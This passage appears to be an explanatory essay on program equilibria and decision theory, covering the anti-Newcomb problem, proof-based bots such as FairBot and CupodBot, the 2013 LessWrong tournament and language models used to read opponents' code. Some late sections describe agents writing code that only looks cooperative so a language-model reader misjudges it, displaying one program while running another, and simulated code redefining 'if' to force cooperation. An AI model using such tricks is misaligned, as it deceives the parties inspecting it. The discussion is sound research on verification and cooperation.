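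A self-confirming linking is safer than the beliefs of the self-predicting agents discussed earlier, which could be false without the agents ever seeing evidence against them. But both parties must hold it. If a player believes that her opponent will decide as she does and the opponent is DefectBot, she cooperates and gets −1. The same problem arises with a predictor that has already acted and expected her to take both boxes. If she now comes to believe that the prediction matches her choice, she takes one box and finds it empty.

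### The anti-Newcomb problem

UDT agents use their source code to find the parts of the world that depend on their decisions. *Identity and quining in UDT*, also on LessWrong, describes a problem in which this costs them money. In the anti-Newcomb problem, the predictor fills the opaque box by the usual rule, but it simulates what a UDT agent would do in the player's place instead of simulating the player.

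A UDT agent recognises the simulation as a computation of her own policy, so for her this is Newcomb's problem. She takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A CDT agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000, because the simulated UDT agent took one box and the predictor therefore put the million in. The table compares this with the original problem and with a version in which the predictor simulates a CDT agent.

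| Whom the predictor simulates | UDT player gets | CDT player gets |
|---|---|---|
| The player herself | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| A UDT agent | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| A CDT agent | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The post argues that UDT is flawed because an agent facing the problem would want to change its own decision theory, but it doesn't treat the problem as an argument for CDT. It traces the flaw to agents identifying themselves by source code alone. It proposes that they also consider their origin and do what a rational precursor, such as the programmer who built them, would have wanted. A programmer who knows that the predictor will simulate UDT whatever she builds has no reason to build a one-boxer.

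The predictor might also simulate the remedy itself, an agent running the correct decision theory (XDT), whatever that turns out to be. The post's author expects an XDT player to take both boxes and get $1,000. If XDT takes both boxes, the opaque box is empty for everybody, so no programmer could do better by building a different agent. A commenter replied that an XDT player controls what the simulated XDT agent does, and could therefore get $1,000,000 by taking one box. Whether XDT takes both boxes is the question at issue, so the argument can't assume it.

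### Whether such problems are fair

The same commenter doubted that the anti-Newcomb problem reveals a flaw specific to UDT. For any decision algorithm, someone can devise a problem that rewards agents for being different from it, so it is unreasonable to demand an algorithm that never loses. Any algorithm does badly in a world designed to destroy it, and another commenter imagined such a world, in which a proton beam destroys any computer that starts to run a given algorithm.

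The author answered that the proton beam is unfair because it responds to the algorithm itself. In what Yudkowsky calls a decision-determined problem, the payoff depends only on the decisions an agent makes, or would make. No theory can be best in every problem, but one might be best in all decision-determined problems. The author claimed that the anti-Newcomb problem is decision-determined, because the contents of the box are the same for every player and only a player's decision affects her winnings. The commenter who wanted XDT to take one box disagreed about the XDT version, because its box's contents depend on an XDT player's decision but not on any other player's.

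Even decision-determined problems can put a particular algorithm at a disadvantage. Suppose the predictor simulates XDT and penalises the player for making the same choice. If XDT is deterministic, an XDT player always incurs the penalty, while other players can avoid it. The author solved this by letting XDT choose at random. If it picks each of *n* options with equal probability, every player has the same 1/*n* chance of matching it.

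Randomising helps less in a problem that Hoang describes. The player must choose one of *n* boxes. A predictor who shares her data and prior calculates the probability that she assigns to choosing each box, then puts the prize in the first box whose probability is at most 1/*n*. The player must therefore expect to choose an empty box with probability at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is 90 per cent for ten boxes. Hoang infers that no decision algorithm can guarantee choices that are best by the agent's own estimates, and that we can at most ask it to make such choices often.

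The dispute about fairness also affects how much to conclude from one-boxers getting rich. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes the case for functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, as resting on the idea that a pattern of behaviour is rational if it is good for the agent. By that standard, CDT loses in Newcomb's problem but wins in the anti-Newcomb problem. One defence of CDT, in a footnote to the dialogue *newcomb university*, is that it is not embarrassing to choose the least bad outcome available to agents like oneself. The million was never available to a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem. A defender of UDT can say much the same about the extra $1,000 in the anti-Newcomb problem, since the opaque box would have been empty for a UDT agent who took it.

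In a comment on the post, Wei Dai suggested a more realistic case. If most agents in the universe used UDT, they might cooperate with strangers in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Humans don't use UDT yet, so they might do better to build an AI that defects when it meets an alien one, for instance when the two sides must choose whether to build up arms. Wei Dai guessed that if both sides used the post's decision theory, the human-built AI's choice would depend on how correlated it believed its designer's reasoning was with that of the alien AI's designer.

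Someone still choosing which program to build can treat the anti-Newcomb problem as one possible case among others. Suppose the predictor simulates the player's own program with probability *v* and a UDT agent otherwise. A UDT program gets $1,000,000 either way, while a CDT program gets an average of 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*v* dollars, so the UDT program is better whenever *v* exceeds 0.001. A player who has just discovered which of the two programs she is running can't use this calculation to switch to the other.

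## Testing a program against opponents it was not written for

A player can choose the program with the highest expected payoff under her beliefs and still do badly. Her opponent may submit a program she did not consider, or one meant for a different equilibrium than she had in mind. She can look for such failures before submitting by testing her program against itself, a rewritten copy of itself, and programs that other people wrote for the same game. She can either run these matches or work out their results.

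### The folk theorem for program games

Two well-designed programs may work badly together, partly because program games have so many equilibria. Tennenholtz showed how many in 2004 by proving a folk theorem, a result about which payoffs are possible in equilibrium.

A player's guaranteed minimum is the highest average payoff she can secure whatever the other player does. In a two-player game, it is also the lowest average payoff the other player can hold her to. Players who choose their actions independently, possibly at random, can reach certain pairs of average payoffs. By the theorem, each such pair that gives both players at least their guaranteed minimums is the outcome of some program equilibrium.

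The proof for two players uses a generalised CliqueBot.

1. Choose the target actions. For each player, also choose a punishment, which is an action (possibly random) that holds the other player to the guaranteed minimum.
2. Write a single program with instructions for both roles. If the other program has the same text, it takes its own part of the target. Otherwise, it carries out the punishment.
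3. If both players submit this program, they get the target payoffs.
4. If one player submits anything else, the other's program punishes her. She gets at most her guaranteed minimum, which is no more than the target gave her.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, the guaranteed minimum is 0 and the punishment is to defect. If the target is mutual cooperation, the program is CliqueBot. The target could also be for player 1 to always cooperate while player 2 cooperates half the time, which gives them 0.5 and 2.5 respectively. This is also an equilibrium, because player 1 would get at most 0 by submitting another text.

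We therefore can't infer much about what each player will get from knowing that two players are in a program equilibrium. The proof also has CliqueBot's weakness, because an extra space in one copy would make both programs punish each other. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, the cooperative programs that tolerate such differences were not enough to prove the theorem for games with any number of players. Later simulation-based programs with shared random numbers went further.

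### Two programs that insist on different outcomes

If we remove the third slot from the earlier meeting example, player 1 still prefers slot 1 and player 2 still prefers slot 2. Each player gets 3 for meeting in their preferred slot, 1 for meeting in the other and 0 for not meeting. Either player can guarantee an expected payoff of 0.75 by choosing their preferred slot with probability 1/4. Meeting in either slot gives both players more than that, so program equilibria can sustain either meeting.

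Suppose player 1's program searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that the other program will choose slot 2. If it finds one, it chooses slot 2, and otherwise it chooses slot 1. This seems sensible. Against a program that always chooses slot 2, it also chooses slot 2, since slot 1 would get it 0. Against one that always chooses slot 1, it gets 3. Player 2 submits the corresponding program, which chooses slot 1 only if it finds a proof that player 1's program will choose slot 1.

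1. Player 2's program chooses slot 2 only if its search fails. A proof that it will choose slot 2 would therefore prove that PA has no proof of a certain statement.
2. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so this would amount to a proof that PA is consistent. PA cannot prove that unless it is inconsistent.
3. Player 1's search therefore fails, and her program chooses slot 1. By the same argument, player 2's program chooses slot 2, and both players get 0.

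Better information would not necessarily help. Suppose each player learns which program the other plans to submit. Player 1's best response is "always slot 1", because player 2's program would find the proof and choose slot 1 too. Player 2's best response is "always slot 2". If both switch, they get 0 again.

If only player 1 switches, the result is an equilibrium that gives her 3 and him 1, and if only player 2 switches, those payoffs are reversed. The players can have completely accurate beliefs about each other's code in either equilibrium, so accuracy doesn't determine which one they reach.

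### Limiting the loss from disagreement

DiGiovanni and colleagues' clause letting the players fall back on slot 3 is a safe Pareto improvement. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to both players' programs that never leaves either player worse off, whatever the original programs were, and sometimes makes at least one better off.

However, the players may disagree about which improvement to adopt. If player 1 offers to renegotiate only to slot 1, and player 2 only to slot 2, they face the original problem again.

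DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program name a set of outcomes it would accept in place of a failed one. If the two sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both players. If they don't overlap, the programs keep their original choices.

Each set can also depend on the other player's program. Suppose player 1 adds slot 3 to her set unconditionally. This helps her if player 2 would accept nothing better for her than slot 3. But if he would have accepted something better, the rule might now pick slot 3 instead. She avoids this risk by adding slot 3 only against programs that would otherwise leave her with a worse outcome than slot 3.

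The method protects what DiGiovanni and colleagues call the Pareto meet minimum. This is the lowest payoff a player gets in any efficient outcome, one where nobody can gain without someone else losing. In the meeting game it is 1 for each player, so the players get at least 1 where they might have got 0.

The players' beliefs about each other's programs may be wrong, as they were when both insisted on their own slots. The guarantee still holds in such cases, but it requires each player to be certain of two things:

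- If the other player's program never renegotiates, it won't punish hers for being willing to, which is the condition that the simpler clause already needed.
- If she adds outcomes that raise the other player's payoff no further than his Pareto meet minimum, his program won't withdraw any of its own offers in response.

The second assumption is plausible because such additions give the other player little to exploit. If she also offered outcomes that were much better for him, he would have a reason to stop accepting her favourite outcome, and the offer might leave her worse off.

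Under these assumptions, a player never lowers her expected payoff by extending her set far enough to secure the minimum. DiGiovanni and colleagues further assume that she extends it when doing so leaves her expected payoff unchanged. But the method doesn't get the players the best compromise. Tossing a coin between slots 1 and 2 would be worth 2 to each, but players with some beliefs will still end up with only 1.

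### Whether different FairBots cooperate

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two programmers may agree to aim for mutual cooperation but use different methods. One might submit a FairBot that searches for proofs, and the other an ε-grounded FairBot, which usually simulates its opponent and copies the result. Oesterheld's note on compatibility shows that these two programs cooperate with each other.

Let X be the statement that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with the proof-based one.

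1. If PA proves X, the proof-based FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.
2. If the proof-based FairBot cooperates, so does the ε-grounded one. It either cooperates without looking or copies its opponent's cooperation.
3. PA can verify both steps, so it proves that X is true if X is provable. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

The proof-based program therefore cooperates, and the other copies it. Randomness is not a serious difficulty, because one can treat the random numbers as a string of bits given to the program and reason separately about the strings that make it cooperate immediately. Two ε-grounded FairBots with different values of ε also cooperate, even if one of the values is 0.

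PrudentBot defects against the ε-grounded FairBot, because its second check requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot, and the ε-grounded FairBot does so only with probability 1 − ε. The ε-grounded FairBot usually copies PrudentBot's defection. If ε is 0.1, PrudentBot averages 0.3 and the ε-grounded FairBot averages −0.1, whereas mutual cooperation would give them 2 each.

Oesterheld repairs this by having PrudentBot look only for a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. The ε-grounded FairBot deters defection only when ε is at most 2/3, so setting θ to 1/3 would cover every useful value of ε.

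With this repair, any two of these three programs form a cooperative equilibrium. Oesterheld's result also covers CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. But CliqueBot defects against all four, and they defect against it. The note mostly ignores limits on proof length, so the earlier question about a length-limited PrudentBot remains open.

### A lenient program that defects against its copy

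A program's apparent friendliness is a poor guide to how it will do in such matches. Two CupodBots do no better against each other than two DupocBots, although CupodBot seems friendlier. It cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect, so it never defects against a program that cooperates with it, whereas DupocBot defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, prove that two CupodBots defect against each other if the limit *k* on proof length is large enough. The reasoning is the same as that showing two DupocBots cooperate, with defection in place of cooperation.

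When Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DupocBots would do, around 95 per cent mistakenly expected the search to find nothing. Someone who made the same guess about two CupodBots would expect them to cooperate.

A test with a small limit would lead to the wrong answer. If *k* is only ten characters, no relevant proof fits, so CupodBot cooperates with its copy and even with DefectBot. A programmer who then gave CupodBot and its copy more computing time would turn their mutual cooperation into mutual defection. Critch and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen to institutions that cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other. They recommend that such institutions adopt policies more like DupocBot's before revealing how they work.

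This 2022 paper was wrong about DIMCID, so its other results are worth checking. Duclaux and colleagues correct that error in an appendix, which does not overturn the theorem about CupodBot. Their method of swapping the two actions supports the theorem, because it turns two cooperating DupocBots into two defecting CupodBots.

### The 2013 tournament

In 2013, readers of LessWrong entered programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament. Each entry was a function in the programming language Scheme that received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return C or D. It played one round against every other entry, and the highest total score won. A program that crashed or ran out of time was scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent was scored as if the program had defected.

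The organiser, AlexMennen, announced the 21 entries' scores in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*. The top three ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. One commenter reran the tournament 100 times and published the average scores.

| Entry | Behaviour | Original score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | Random, defecting about 80 per cent of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
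| rpglover64 | Random, with even odds | 38 | 32.03 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Random, with even odds | 36 | 32.48 |
| selbram | Defected against everyone in the original run | 34 | 36.15 |
| Quinn | Defected against everyone except CooperateBots | 33 | 37.08 |
| Three CooperateBots | Always cooperated | 24, 26 and 28 | About 26.1 each |

The original ranking depended a good deal on luck. The three CooperateBots behaved identically, but their scores differed by up to four points, and Margaret Sy's winning entry came third on average.

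Random programs also benefited from opponents that simulated one of their moves and responded to the result. A random program may cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real match. An opponent can reduce this risk by repeating the simulation, but most entrants hadn't expected so many random programs.

Other checks failed because they looked only at features of the opponent's text. The last-place entry cooperated with selbram's program because the word "quine" appeared in its code. It would also have cooperated with a plain DefectBot, whose code contained none of the three words the entry searched for. Another entry used a more elaborate simulation, but crashed whenever the simulated program tried to run code of its own.

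Reading code may still have been useful. Two of the more complex programs that simulated their opponents, BloodyShrimp's and NateBot, came fourth and fifth in the reruns, ahead of both programs that chose their moves with even odds. Selbram's entry also simulated opponents. Selbram had expected more programs to copy its move, and so more mutual cooperation.

One of the entrants who submitted CooperateBot tested it beforehand against his own versions of many strategies that people had discussed online. It did fairly well against them, and several of those strategies rewarded cooperation. The actual field contained many more programs that defected or chose at random, and the CooperateBots finished 16th, 17th and 18th in the reruns.

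The tournament also never matched a program with itself, which is an important test. One entrant noticed before the deadline that his program cooperated with DefectBot and defected against a copy of itself, but he submitted it anyway. In the discussion before the tournament, a participant suggested a stricter check, in which two versions of a program that behave as the original does but have very different texts play each other. If they don't cooperate, the program probably recognises itself only by its text, as CliqueBot does.

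### Language models as readers of code

Proof searches are slow, and checks for particular words are unreliable. A language model might be a compromise, since it can read a program and estimate what it does without proving anything. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use language models this way in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*.

Neural networks usually store a policy as millions of numbers, which another agent can't easily interpret. Lin and colleagues instead represent each agent's policy as ordinary source code. A language model receives the opponent's current code and writes a program in response. After the programs have played, the model receives written feedback on the score and any errors that unit tests found in its code. It then uses this feedback to revise the program while the opponent's code stays fixed, and the process repeats.

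Lin and colleagues report that the method effectively solves several standard coordination games, where players choose from a small set of actions. They also report success in Level-Based Foraging, a cooperative task where agents coordinate their movements on a grid over many steps. They credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner with first publishing the idea of using language models as approximate interpreters, and released their own work as a technical report.

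These cooperative tasks are a limited test of the approach because an agent generally gains by writing code that its partner can understand. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it might gain by writing code that only looks cooperative. A sound proof system can't prove that a defector cooperates, but a language model can misread a program without anything revealing the mistake.

The method also improves each program against the opponent's current code, as happened in the meeting example when the players switched to "always slot 1" and "always slot 2". A high score against that code doesn't show how well the program would do against another opponent. To find out, one would have to test it against programs that played no part in its revision.

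### Whether the displayed code is the code that runs

All these methods assume that the code a player displays is the code that will choose her action. Suppose an opponent displays FairBot, but there is only a probability *v* that he will actually run it. Otherwise he will run DefectBot. If the player submits FairBot, it cooperates with the displayed program and earns an average of

2*v* − (1 − *v*) = 3*v* − 1

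If she submits DefectBot, she gets 0 either way, so FairBot is the better choice only if *v* exceeds 1/3. A perfect proof about the displayed code would not raise *v*.

The player's estimate of *v* should also take the opponent's incentives into account. If she submits FairBot, he can display FairBot and run it, which gets him 2, or display FairBot but run DefectBot, which gets him 3 if nobody notices. If an inspection exposes the substitution, her program defects and he gets 0. When this happens with probability *d*, his expected payoff from cheating is 3(1 − *d*), so honesty is better for him only if *d* exceeds 1/3. If there is no inspection, he always does better by cheating, so she should not expect *v* to be high.

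A trusted third party can remove this problem by running the programs. In the tournament, AlexMennen gave each program its opponent's source code and ran both himself. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention smart contracts, blockchain programs that could carry out transactions depending on other parties' contracts. Critch and colleagues imagine representatives of each institution inspecting the other's policies, culture and staff. Such an inspection is useful only if the inspected institution doesn't change these before it acts.

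Even a trusted organiser has to keep the programs from interfering with each other. After the tournament, an entrant called nshepperd noticed that simulated code might be able to alter definitions used by the program simulating it. He suggested that a program might exploit this by redefining "if" to force its opponent to cooperate. AlexMennen would still be running the opponent's displayed code, but that code would no longer behave as written.
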